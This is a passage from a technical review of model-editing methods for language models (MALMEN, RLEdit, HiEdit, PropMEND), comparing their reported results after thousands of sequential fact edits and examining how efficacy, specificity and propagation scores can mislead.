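Gu and colleagues also tested Llama 2's other abilities after 8,000 zsRE edits. With MALMEN, the model's score fell from 81.5 to 34.7 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 53.4 to 27.4 on a similar test with pairs of questions. Its score on CommonQA, a test of common-sense questions, fell only from 32.8 to 29.8. The two large drops suggest that measuring specificity on factual questions can miss serious damage. However, the unedited model scored 13.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25, so these tests may partly measure whether the model answers in the expected format.

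### Garbled answers, reversed questions and training cost

Tan and colleagues list some of MALMEN's errors on T5-XL. Most wrong answers are close to the target, with one token wrong. The edited model gave the record label of the group Sub Noize Souljaz as "Rawurban Noize Records" instead of "Suburban Noize Records", and the launch date of the satellite Kosmos 611 as September 1973 instead of November 1973. When asked a rephrased question about Jane Seymour's mother, Margery Wentworth, it answered "Margery Sehighworth".

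Unrelated answers broke in the same way. The city in *Sex and the City* became "San York City", and AC/DC became "Michael/DC". MALMEN fits each answer token as a separate column of D, which may be why one token can go wrong while its neighbours stay right. All of these answers get partial credit if the score counts correct tokens.

Tan and colleagues found that MALMEN's edits also fail to carry over to reversed questions, such as from "What is the capital of France?" to "Which country has Paris as its capital?" Their definition of equivalent questions includes such reversals, but their generalization score tests only rephrasings. Meng and colleagues report the same limit for MEMIT, which needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

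This failure is expected from the formula for S. An edit moves the output towards the edited answer for inputs that resemble the edited question's. The reversed question has a different input and needs a different answer, "France", which the edit did not make more likely.

Training time grows in proportion to the number of facts in a batch, even though memory use barely grows, because every training step runs the language model on each edit, its rephrasing and an unrelated question. When Li and colleagues timed these operations for batches of 8,192 edits, the locality loss took 29% of the time, because it needs the outputs of both the original and the edited model. Collecting u and δ took even longer.

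Tan and colleagues accept this drawback because one training run is then enough for thousands of edits. Those edits have to be made together, because the editor trains on the unedited model and MALMEN does poorly when applied batch after batch. However, *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports large gains from training the editor on sequences of edits.

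## Applying edits one after another: stale editors and RLEdit

Facts change at different times, so whoever maintains a model will want to edit it repeatedly. MEND and MALMEN train their editors only on gradients of the unedited model. The first edit in a sequence matches that training, but by the hundredth the editor is stale, because it receives u and δ from a model that 99 earlier updates have changed.

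For edits of one token each, the weights after T edits are

W_T = W₀ + Σₜ ΔWₜ, with ΔWₜ = −α δ̃ₜũₜᵀ.

This is the same kind of sum as in batch editing, except that uₜ and δₜ now come from the model with weights Wₜ₋₁. In principle this helps, because δₜ reflects the effects of earlier edits and a good editor could compensate for them. But it doesn't help the earlier edits themselves, because the editor never revisits them.

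The two conflicting edits from the MALMEN example illustrate both problems. The output for u₁ = (1, 0) should rise by 1, and the output for u₂ = (0.8, 0.6) should fall by 1. The first update, (1, 0), raises the output for u₁ by 1 but also raises the output for u₂ by 0.8. A stale editor ignores this and adds (−0.8, −0.6), as it would have on the original model, so both edits end up with a fifth of their intended effect. An editor that adapts to the current model adds (−1.44, −1.08) instead. The second edit then works in full, but the output for u₁ ends 0.44 below its starting value instead of 1 above it, so an editor can undo earlier edits even when it adapts to the current model.

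In a real model, changing an earlier layer also shifts u, and MEND's fixed normalisation statistics fit the new vectors less and less well.

### Training on ten edits in a row

One remedy is to let the editor practise on models it has already edited. *Methods for Detecting, Updating, and Visualizing Model Beliefs* (2021) introduced a training objective for this, and Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, published a revised version of the work. They kept the design of KnowledgeEditor and worked with models of about 100 million parameters. Training applies r edits in a row and adds up the loss after each one:

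L_seq = Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θᵢ), for i = 1, …, r,

where θᵢ stands for the weights after edit i. Each L rewards the new answer, on the original question and on paraphrases, and penalises changes to other answers.

Training treats θᵢ₋₁ as a constant when computing the gradient for edit i, so that memory use does not grow with r. The editor thus learns to edit a model that has already changed, but it gets no signal about how an update will affect later edits. The loss also doesn't measure whether earlier edits still hold.

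The table gives results for BART-base after ten consecutive zsRE edits, each correcting a wrong answer. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Edits that hold | Other answers unchanged | Change in accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 82.7 | 40.5 | −2.4 |
| Editor trained on single edits | 0.1 | 0.05 | −21.0 |
| Editor trained on ten edits in a row | 87.6 | 47.2 | −1.7 |

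Besides forgetting, the editor trained on single edits broke the model within ten updates, preserving almost none of its other answers. The two versions of the work describe this editor differently. In the 2021 version, it uses the new objective with one edit at a time, which would make training on sequences the only difference from the editor in the last row. In the 2023 version, it is the original KnowledgeEditor, which also differs in its training answers, its loss terms and the number of small steps per edit. The gap is so large that training on sequences almost certainly matters, but how much it contributes is uncertain.

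The benefit over ordinary gradient descent is much smaller, at about five points. On FEVER, gradient descent was clearly better. It raised accuracy on other claims by 1.2 points, whereas the sequence-trained editor lowered it by 12. Even the best editor in the table changed more than half of the model's other answers. The Wikidata5m dataset pairs each edit with a different question about the same subject, and only 7% of the answers to those questions stayed the same after ten edits.

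### How RLEdit trains on a whole sequence

RLEdit extends this kind of training to thousands of edits on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, which introduced the method, puts the limit of earlier editor networks at around 100 sequential edits. RLEdit's training works as follows:

1. Draw a sequence of edits, or of small batches, from the training set and start from the original weights W₀.
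2. For edit t, run the current model on the edit pair to get u and δ, pass them through the editor, and apply the update: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + ΔWₜ.
3. Compute a loss on the current edit and the k edits before it.
4. Continue to the next edit without resetting the weights.
5. At the end of the sequence, add up the losses, adjust the editor once, and start again from W₀ with a new sequence.

The loss for step t is

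ℓₜ = Σᵢ μᵗ⁻ⁱ (Lₑ,ᵢ + c · L_loc,ᵢ) + η‖ΔWₜ‖², for i = t − k, …, t.

Here Lₑ,ᵢ and L_loc,ᵢ are MEND's edit and locality losses, computed for edit i. RLEdit uses k = 10, μ = 0.95 and η = 0.0001. An edit's weight decays slowly, to 0.60 for the tenth edit back, so the ten previous edits together have 7.6 times the weight of the current one. The last term penalises large updates.

(The published equation evaluates the loss on Wₜ₋₁, which edit t cannot affect. The pseudocode uses Wₜ, as here, but omits the decay.)

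The locality loss always compares the current model with the original one. If it compared each model with its predecessor, many small changes could add up to a large one without any single step producing a large loss. RLEdit also gives locality less weight than MEND does. The factor c is between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with the equivalent of 10 in MEND.

The developers removed parts of the method one at a time and applied 2,000 zsRE edits in 20 batches of 100. The table shows efficacy in percent.

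| Version | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 88.7 | 89.2 | 84.6 |
| No training on sequences | 0.6 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| No loss on previous edits | 88.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| No penalty on update size | 88.6 | 89.2 | 85.2 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from training on sequences. Leaving out the loss on previous edits lowered generalization by only one to three points. The developers call this loss one of the keys to going beyond 10,000 edits, but the ablation stops at 2,000, so it doesn't test that claim. The small effect suggests that sequence training helps mainly by keeping the model from breaking down, and less by protecting particular edits.

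### Is it reinforcement learning?

The developers describe the editor as an agent. Its action is a weight change, its state consists of the model's current weights and the next edit, and its reward is the negative of the loss. In most reinforcement learning, the agent tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and does not know how the number would have differed for a slightly different action. A standard method therefore samples actions a from a probability distribution π(a | s) and estimates the gradient of the expected reward R from

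∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ log π(a | s)],

which makes actions more likely when they happen to earn a high reward.

RLEdit's editor returns one definite update instead of sampling an action. The loss is a differentiable function of the weights, so training backpropagates the total loss into the editor. Since Wₜ is the sum of W₀ and all updates so far, the gradient of ℓₜ contains information about how each of those updates should have differed at every weight. A single reward would contain very little information about which weights to change, because one feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 8B has about 59 million of them. The procedure is closer to training a recurrent network, which applies the same small network at every step and learns from the error over the whole sequence.

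Some reinforcement learning methods do differentiate through a known model of the environment, so the name is loose but not plainly wrong. The formal argument for it is weaker. An appendix tries to prove that sequential editing is a Markov decision process, a setting in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The proof adds random noise to the editor's output, but the algorithm contains none. The noise is also unnecessary, because a process without randomness can be a Markov decision process. More seriously, the reward depends on the ten previous edits, which the paper's definition of the state leaves out. Adding them to the state would repair the argument.

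RLEdit as published needs a differentiable loss, whereas a method that learned from sampled rewards could use any score, such as a human's judgment of the edited model's answers.

### 8,000 edits in 400 batches

In the main comparison, RLEdit's developers applied 8,000 zsRE edits in 400 batches of 20 and tested all of them at the end. The comparison includes AlphaEdit, which calculates each weight change without an editor network and then removes the part that would affect a sample of existing knowledge. Each table cell gives efficacy and then specificity, in percent.

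| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.1 / 8.3 | 12.9 / 0.1 | 32.8 / 42.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 / 29.1 | 81.2 / 30.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.8 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 / 2.1 | 46.6 / 19.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 / 44.8 | 84.4 / 37.2 | 71.1 / 27.4 |

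*HiEdit* reports 36.6% efficacy and 38.6% specificity for an unedited Llama 3 8B on zsRE. Compared with those scores, MALMEN left the model less accurate on the edited facts than before editing, and MEND left it unable to answer anything. RLEdit's specificity of 44.8% is above the unedited score, possibly because thousands of question-and-answer edits also taught the model the expected answer format. The comparison is rough because RLEdit's developers used the instruction-tuned versions of the models.

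For the retrained editors' rows, the developers kept retraining MEND and MALMEN on the model as edited so far, which tests whether staleness explains the failures. They say in one place that they retrained after every new edit and in another that they did so every three batches, but even at the longer interval an editor was never more than 40 edits out of date. MEND still scored 0, 8.8 and 0, and retraining helped MALMEN only modestly, so staleness cannot be the whole explanation.

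Retraining adapts the editor to the current model, but MEND's loss doesn't require the editor to preserve earlier edits. If the locality loss also uses the current model as its reference, as in MEND's normal training, the editor learns to preserve any existing damage to the model. Once the model has broken down, retraining the editor can't restore it. RLEdit's training addresses both accumulated damage and staleness, because it runs through the whole sequence of edits and compares the model at every step with the original.

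The same comparison includes an exception on FEVER. On Gemma 2, the MALMEN editor that was never retrained reached 94.6% efficacy and 68.7% specificity after 8,000 edits, close to RLEdit's 95.4% and 68.8%. Retraining lowered its efficacy to 88.3%. On Llama 3, however, MALMEN's efficacy on FEVER was 0.01%. A stale editor can evidently keep working through hundreds of updates on one model and ruin another, so results also depend on the model and the choice of layers and settings. Published baseline scores vary considerably too. MEND's efficacy on Gemma 2, for example, is 0% in the table above but 20.8% in HiEdit's test with 8,000 zsRE edits.

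A test that applied sequence training to the existing editors provides better evidence for it. With 2,000 edits, sequence training raised MEND's average score by 22.9% and MALMEN's by 51.9%.

### Sequences of up to 20,000 edits

RLEdit's developers also varied the number of edits on Llama 3, always in batches of 100. AlphaEdit was the only other method that stayed competitive on both zsRE and CounterFact. The table gives efficacy on zsRE and generalization on CounterFact, in percent.

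| Edits | zsRE: AlphaEdit | zsRE: RLEdit | CounterFact: AlphaEdit | CounterFact: RLEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 94.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 62.4 |
| 5,000 | 93.8 | 85.5 | 92.4 | 61.0 |
| 10,000 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 62.3 |
| 15,000 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 69.3 | not run |
| 20,000 | 77.7 | 91.4 | 63.9 | not run |

On zsRE, AlphaEdit had a higher edit success rate up to 10,000 edits, and RLEdit had a higher one from 15,000. RLEdit's specificity was higher throughout, reaching 42.0% against AlphaEdit's 28.0% after 20,000 edits. RLEdit's main advantage is that its scores barely decline as the number of edits grows.

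The CounterFact results are much less favourable. The scores there only compare the new answer with the true one, and RLEdit's 62% on Llama 3 is not far above the nearly 50% reached by models that MEND had broken. CounterFact is also too small for longer tests, because RLEdit needs about half of it as training data.

Batch size affects training more than it affects the final scores. The developers split 5,000 zsRE edits into batches in seven ways, from 10 batches of 500 to 1,000 batches of five, and report good results for all of them. But training on very large batches took a lot of memory, and training on long sequences of tiny batches was unstable and often failed to converge.

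After 3,000 edits, the edited Llama 3 performed about as well as the original on six general language tests. But HiEdit's developers continued to 20,000 edits and found that RLEdit's scores on most of these tests dropped sharply after 5,000.

### Choosing layers for each edit: HiEdit

For zsRE edits on Llama 3, RLEdit changes the same 12 feed-forward matrices every time. HiEdit (April 2026) changes only six, which a second small network, the selector, chooses for each edit. Its developers reason that different facts depend on different layers, so changing all 12 damages other knowledge for no benefit.

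The selector takes u and δ from every candidate matrix and returns one importance score per matrix. HiEdit edits the matrices with the K highest scores, where K is half the number of candidates. This yields a mask m with a 1 for each chosen matrix and a 0 for each of the others. The mask is a problem for backpropagation, because a small change in the scores z usually leaves the choice as it was, so the gradient is zero. HiEdit gets round this by writing the mask as

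m = sg(m − z) + z,

where sg marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as constant. The value is still m, but the gradient passes through z as if the scores themselves had been the mask. This trick is known as a straight-through estimator. The selector is cheap, with 4.8 million parameters against 153 million for the MEND-style editor it controls.

The selector's reward is the reward for editing the chosen matrices minus the reward for editing all of them, so it is positive only when the smaller edit does better. Removing this comparison lowered performance by 4% on average, though efficacy on zsRE rose by about a point with a MALMEN-style editor on Llama 3.

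The HiEdit paper tested 8,000 edits applied one at a time, so the weights changed 8,000 times, compared with 400 in RLEdit's main test. It also measured retention, the average of efficacy and generalization on the first 500 edits after all 8,000 had been applied. For each method, the table shows the better of a MEND-style and a MALMEN-style editor.

| Model and edits | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Retention |
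|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, zsRE | RLEdit | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 70.7 |
| | HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 2, zsRE | RLEdit | 69.1 | 65.9 | 25.2 | 57.7 |
| | HiEdit | 82.1 | 78.4 | 32.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | RLEdit | 66.4 | 55.3 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| | HiEdit | 66.5 | 55.7 | 45.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 2, CounterFact | RLEdit | 55.5 | 49.9 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| | HiEdit | 64.1 | 52.8 | 43.6 | 54.0 |

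RLEdit holds up reasonably well in this harder test on Llama 3, but it forgets some edits. Its retention on zsRE is about ten points below its average over all 8,000 edits, and HiEdit narrows that gap to six points. HiEdit's gains over RLEdit are large on Gemma 2 and small on Llama 3, where the CounterFact scores hardly differ. Under a stricter measure, which requires the new CounterFact answer to be the model's top choice, efficacy on Llama 3 fell to 27.9% for RLEdit and 31.7% for HiEdit.

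Some of HiEdit's benefit comes from changing fewer matrices. The HiEdit paper compares the method with editing six matrices chosen at random, and states that all versions used MEND-style editors. But the HiEdit scores in that comparison match those listed elsewhere in the paper for a MALMEN-style editor. The table below uses the paper's MEND-style scores throughout, for zsRE edits on Llama 3.

| Matrices changed per edit | Efficacy | Specificity | Retention |
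|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 (RLEdit) | 80.1 | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| Six with the largest gradients | 74.6 | 23.3 | 58.9 |
| Six at random, only when editing | 81.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Six at random, in training and editing | 80.1 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| Six chosen by HiEdit's selector | 83.6 | 41.8 | 73.7 |

Choosing matrices at random produces roughly half of HiEdit's gain in retention and between a quarter and a half of its gain in specificity. The selector accounts for the rest. Picking the matrices with the largest gradients was worse than changing all 12. Mishra and colleagues had done well with a similar rule, but they used it to choose one layer for all edits and then made single edits.

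It is less clear whether the selector finds where each fact is stored. Over 2,000 edits, it chose layer 13 more than 88% of the time. It favoured layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases, but the evidence for this comes from 32 edits. The developers did not try using the six most frequently chosen matrices for every edit, a test that would show how much the choice needs to vary between edits.

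In one published example, an early edit changed Llama 3 to give Bethlehem Steel as the builder of the ship USS Leedstown. With RLEdit, the model's answer was General Motors after 2,000 edits and the English shipbuilder Swan Hunter after 10,000. With HiEdit, the answer was still Bethlehem Steel after 20,000 edits, although after 2,000 it was the company's name repeated six times.

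## What the scores measure and what edits fail to carry over

Sequential-editing papers rank methods by efficacy, generalization and specificity after thousands of edits. All three scores can rise for reasons other than a successful edit, and none measures whether the model changes the answers that follow from its new facts.

### Specificity can rise because answers have changed

UltraEdit and StableEdit, two methods without a trained editor network, score well after 20,000 edits. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), like Tan and colleagues, measures specificity against reference answers, not against the model's answers before editing. The scores in the table come from *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives specificity in percent, before any edit and after 20,000 edits with StableEdit.

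| Model | FEVER | zsRE | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 → 69.2 | 38.9 → 48.2 | 27.2 → 69.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 → 83.9 | 48.1 → 50.3 | 31.1 → 68.4 |
| GPT-J | 15.9 → 79.9 | 27.3 → 31.5 | 22.2 → 67.2 |

FEVER has two labels, so guessing would score about 50% if both were equally common. The unedited Llama 3 scores 0.26%, so it almost never answers with either label. After 20,000 edits, each pairing a claim with a label, it has learned the answer format. Its score on unrelated claims rises to 69.24%, which means that at least 69% of its answers to them changed. Under De Cao and colleagues' definition of locality, which counts unchanged predictions, the same model would score at most 31%.

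Once a model uses the labels, specificity seems to depend more on the model than on the editing method. When Gu and colleagues edited Llama 3 with FEVER claims, specificity was 67.8% for MALMEN, 68.7% for RLEdit and 67.1% for UltraEdit.

UltraEditBench is a set of more than two million edits that Gu and colleagues built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the edit questions and the unrelated questions in the same style, such as "What type of place is Mechanicsville, Delaware?" With UltraEdit, Llama 3's specificity, its score on the unrelated questions, was 68.7% after 20,000 edits and 78.1% after two million. The score was probably higher after more edits because they trained the model to answer this kind of question. Mitchell and colleagues had suspected a small effect like this in their T5 models.

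A drop in specificity well below the unedited model's score is a sign of damage. But the score can also rise despite damage, because a model that has learned the format may gain more correct answers than it loses, so a rise is not evidence of locality. A better test would teach the model the format before the first edit and then count how many of its answers the edits change.

### RLEdit at 14% and at 97%

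Baseline scores can differ greatly between papers. Both groups tested RLEdit with 20,000 FEVER edits in batches of 100. Each cell gives efficacy, then specificity, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | RLEdit in Gu and colleagues | RLEdit in Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9.6 / 15.9 | 14.3 / 14.1 | 97.3 / 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 96.9 / 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 94.0 / 68.7 | 91.4 / 42.0 |
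| Mistral 7B | 0.4 / 2.0 | 92.4 / 71.9 | 92.4 / 71.9 |

Scores of 14% and 0% are far below guessing between two labels, so these edited models mostly gave neither label. A failed training run or an unsuitable choice of layers could cause this. Gu and colleagues trained RLEdit's editor on as many examples as they later edited, and say they used the layers chosen by RLEdit's developers. Those developers had found that training was sometimes unstable.

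The Mistral scores in the two papers agree to two decimal places, as do most of the other baseline scores. Ma and colleagues therefore probably reused many of the earlier figures and re-ran only some of the methods, so the agreement on Mistral is not independent confirmation.

RLEdit can probably reach about 97% efficacy on GPT-J, because a model is very unlikely to learn 20,000 labels by accident and Ma and colleagues had no reason to favor a rival method. The 14% score shows only that one configuration failed. It does not justify ranking UltraEdit 83 points above RLEdit, because UltraEdit's 97.5% is practically equal to RLEdit's better result. But the failures suggest that RLEdit needs careful tuning, and even in the later paper its specificity on Llama 3 is 27 points lower than in the earlier one.

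The two papers' results also differ on datasets other than FEVER. On WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to Wikidata, RLEdit's efficacy with Qwen2.5 is 2.8% in one paper and 55.9% in the other. On zsRE, AlphaEdit's efficacy with Llama 3 is 74.3% in one and 86.1% in the other.

MEND's results on FEVER also call for caution. After 20,000 edits, its efficacy was 0% on Mistral, 36.2% on Llama 3, 52.8% on GPT-J and 76.4% on Qwen2.5. The GPT-J score is far above the unedited model's 9.6%. But if the target labels were random, as Ma and colleagues say is typical, that score is close to what guessing would achieve, and MEND may have taught GPT-J little more than the two labels.

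### Scoring answers without supplying the correct tokens

Many editing tests supply part of the correct answer while they score it. For an answer with tokens y₁, …, yₖ, the usual score is

(1/k) Σᵢ 1[argmaxₐ p(a | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁; θ′) = yᵢ].

The model predicts each token after reading the question and the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't affect later ones, and the test ends after exactly k tokens.

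Some published outputs appear to come from this procedure. Gu and colleagues list "Oliviergium" as the unedited Llama 3's answer to a question about the citizenship of Olivier Renard, with "belgie" as the target. The model presumably began with "Olivier", and the test then supplied "bel", which the model continued with "gium". Some of MALMEN's garbled answers, such as "San York City", also appear to have arisen this way, with the model predicting "San", then receiving "New" and continuing with "York". This explains them more simply than MALMEN's separate treatment of each token does.

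Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens as it predicts each token, inflates scores only if partly correct answers earn credit. A model that gets every token right this way would also produce the whole answer on its own, as long as it always picks its most probable token. Mitchell's code counts an edit as successful only if every token is right, so teacher forcing does not inflate the edit success in the original MEND results.

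In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual test with a more realistic one, in which an instruction precedes the question, the model generates its own answer until it stops by itself, and another language model judges whether the answer is right. Besides zsRE and CounterFact, they used QAEdit, their own set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. On QAEdit, they edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly. The table gives MEND's scores in percent, with each edit applied separately to the original model.

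| Model and edits | Efficacy: usual test | realistic test | Generalization: usual test | realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, zsRE | 96.7 | 28.8 | 94.9 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 99.7 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, QAEdit | 94.2 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, zsRE | 97.7 | 71.9 | 96.3 | 65.7 |
| Mistral 7B, CounterFact | 82.0 | 43.1 | 35.5 | 14.9 |
| Mistral 7B, QAEdit | 90.3 | 54.4 | 89.5 | 51.6 |

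Efficacy fell for other methods too. Averaged over all methods and models, it dropped from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. On Mistral, MEND had the highest efficacy of the six methods with zsRE edits and came within two percentage points of the highest with QAEdit. On Llama 2, it scored much lower with QAEdit than fine-tuning, which reached 61.1%.

The realistic test differs from the usual one in four ways, so Yang and colleagues introduced the differences one by one on Llama 3, using 3,000 questions from QAEdit. They left out MEND because it was incompatible with that model's architecture. The table below gives efficacy in percent, and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. ROME is a predecessor of MEMIT that edits one fact at a time.

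| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| No correct tokens supplied | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Whole answer judged right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Withholding the correct tokens lowers scores by 8 to 14 points, while letting the model generate until it stops on its own lowers them by 17 to 23. In one example, the edited model correctly names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then keeps repeating his name. In another, it gives the target answer, Mary Kom, and goes on to describe her boxing career.

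In such cases the model has learned the new answer but not where to stop. The 33.3% for MEND on Llama 2 therefore better reflects the share of edits that produced a usable answer than the share of facts the model learned. It is unknown how much of MEND's own drop in score comes from failing to stop.

MEND, however, collapses in sequential editing whichever test is used. After 1,000 QAEdit edits applied one at a time, its efficacy and its accuracy on unrelated questions were zero on both Llama 2 and Mistral under both tests. Applying the edits in batches of up to 16 did not help.

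Gu and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers after 20,000 zsRE edits. Each cell gives two efficacy percentages, first by the usual score and then by the judge.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.3 / 58.5 | 16.3 / 0.1 |
| RLEdit | 72.6 / 7.8 | 91.3 / 47.1 | 84.7 / 17.1 |
| UltraEdit | 85.3 / 24.5 | 90.1 / 52.9 | 82.0 / 32.7 |

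On Llama 3, AlphaEdit has the lowest of the three usual scores but the highest judged score. On Mistral, RLEdit's efficacy is 72.6% by the usual measure and 7.8% by the judge's. The judge is told to mark a correct answer wrong if the model keeps repeating it, so failure to stop may again explain part of the difference. Even so, the usual scores are a poor guide to how often an edited model gives a usable answer, or to which method is best.

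### Facts that follow from an edit

Changing one fact usually changes others. If Keir Starmer becomes prime minister of the UK, the answer to "What political party is the prime minister of the UK associated with?" becomes the Labour Party. Researchers call this propagation. MEND's Astra edit instead changed answers that should have stayed the same, by spreading the answer Opel to cars that Opel does not make.

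Cohen and colleagues built a dataset called RippleEdits to test propagation. In one example, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe, a medieval member of parliament, a brother of the musician Prince. The questions are of six kinds:

- **Logical consequences:** Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? The answer now includes Prince.
- **A further fact about the new answer:** What are the professions of Prince's siblings? They now include member of parliament.
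- **Another route to the subject:** Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? Prince founded it, so the answer includes Carminowe.
- **Another name for the subject:** Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson?
- **Other correct answers:** Prince's sister Tyka Nelson is still his sibling.
- **Other facts about the subject:** Prince's mother is still Mattie Shaw.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, point out that a model can answer many of these questions by copying a name from the edit, so they separated questions whose answer appears in the edit from the rest. They also trained their model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to give short answers before editing it, which reduces the problem of edits teaching the format.

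The table gives results for single edits. The first two columns cover questions whose answers should reflect the edit, and the last covers questions whose answers do not appear in the edit and should not change. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and scores are percentages.

| Method | Answer in the edit | Answer not in the edit | Answer should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
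| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| MEND, PropMEND's data and middle layers | 63.5 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

MEND makes the model repeat the new answer but does not improve its performance on facts that follow from that answer. Its score of 8.2% is slightly below the unedited model's. The edited model correctly answered 80.8% of the questions that used another name for the subject, but only 10.2% of those that asked for a further fact about the new answer.

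One likely reason is that MEND's training rewards giving the new answer to a rephrased question but doesn't test facts that follow from that answer. The location of MEND's changes may be another. To name the prime minister's party, a model has to retrieve the prime minister's name and then that person's party, probably in successive layers. If an edit introduces the new name only in the last three blocks, few layers remain for the second step.

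In tests with longer sequences, edits also carry over to rephrasings much better than to combinations of facts. WikiBigEdit includes questions that join two edited facts and leave out the entity that connects them. After 17,000 edits with UltraEdit, Llama 3's score rose from 35.5% to 73.5% on ordinary rephrasings and from 32.7% to 66.6% on questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. On the combined questions it rose only from 26.4% to 35.6%, and some of that gain may come from learning the format. MEND scored zero on the combined questions, but because it also failed on the edited questions themselves, its zero isn't evidence about propagation.

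### PropMEND: training the editor on implied questions

PropMEND (June 2025) keeps MEND's editor network but changes what it trains on. The new fact is now a piece of text f, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", instead of a question and an answer. MEND computes u and δ from −log p(y | x; θ), which covers only the answer. PropMEND's inner loss covers every token of the text:

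L_inner = −log p(f; θ) = −Σᵢ log p(fᵢ | f₁…fᵢ₋₁; θ).

The gradient therefore contains information about how the model predicts the whole sentence, not only the name at its end.

The larger change is in the outer loop. Each training fact comes with P questions that follow from it, q₁, …, q_P, and their answers a₁, …, a_P. PropMEND replaces MEND's loss on a rephrasing with

Lₑ = −(1/P) Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | qⱼ; θ′).

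The total loss is still 0.1 Lₑ + L_loc, with the same locality loss on an unrelated question. For the Starmer sentence, the editor's loss is low only if the updated model can name the prime minister's party or year of birth. The training data contain these answers but f does not, so the update has to connect the new fact with what the model already knows. After training, PropMEND needs only the text of a new fact, not questions or answers about its consequences.

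PropMEND also edits more layers. In the 16-block Llama model, it changes the feed-forward matrices of the top 12 blocks instead of the top three.

On RippleEdits, PropMEND raised the score for answers that do not appear in the edit from 9.2% to 22.4%, which matches the score from putting the fact in the prompt. Specificity, the score for answers that should not change, also rose, from 27.7% to 35.4%. The training set contains many questions of this kind, so the editor may have made the model better at answering them in general. This is another case where higher specificity does not mean that the model's behaviour stayed the same.

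Low scores on RippleEdits are also hard to interpret because many of its questions concern obscure people. A model that cannot name Starmer's siblings cannot name the prime minister's siblings either, even if an edit has successfully changed the prime minister to Starmer.

### Unseen entities and relations

Liu and colleagues built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, around facts that small models mostly know. Each edit is a short story that links an invented person or company to three well-known entities. In one, Adam Jacobson is born in the United States, spends most of his adult life in South Korea and retires to China. A typical question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. For the specificity test, the model is asked directly for the currency of the United States.

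The dataset draws on 189 real entities and 38 relations, such as "currency of" or "capital of". The editor trained on 4,000 stories. Separate test sets contain entities, relations, or both that never occurred in training. The table gives the share of indirect questions that Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly. MEND needs questions and answers, so Liu and colleagues split each story into three edits for it.

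| Method | Both seen in training | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Story placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

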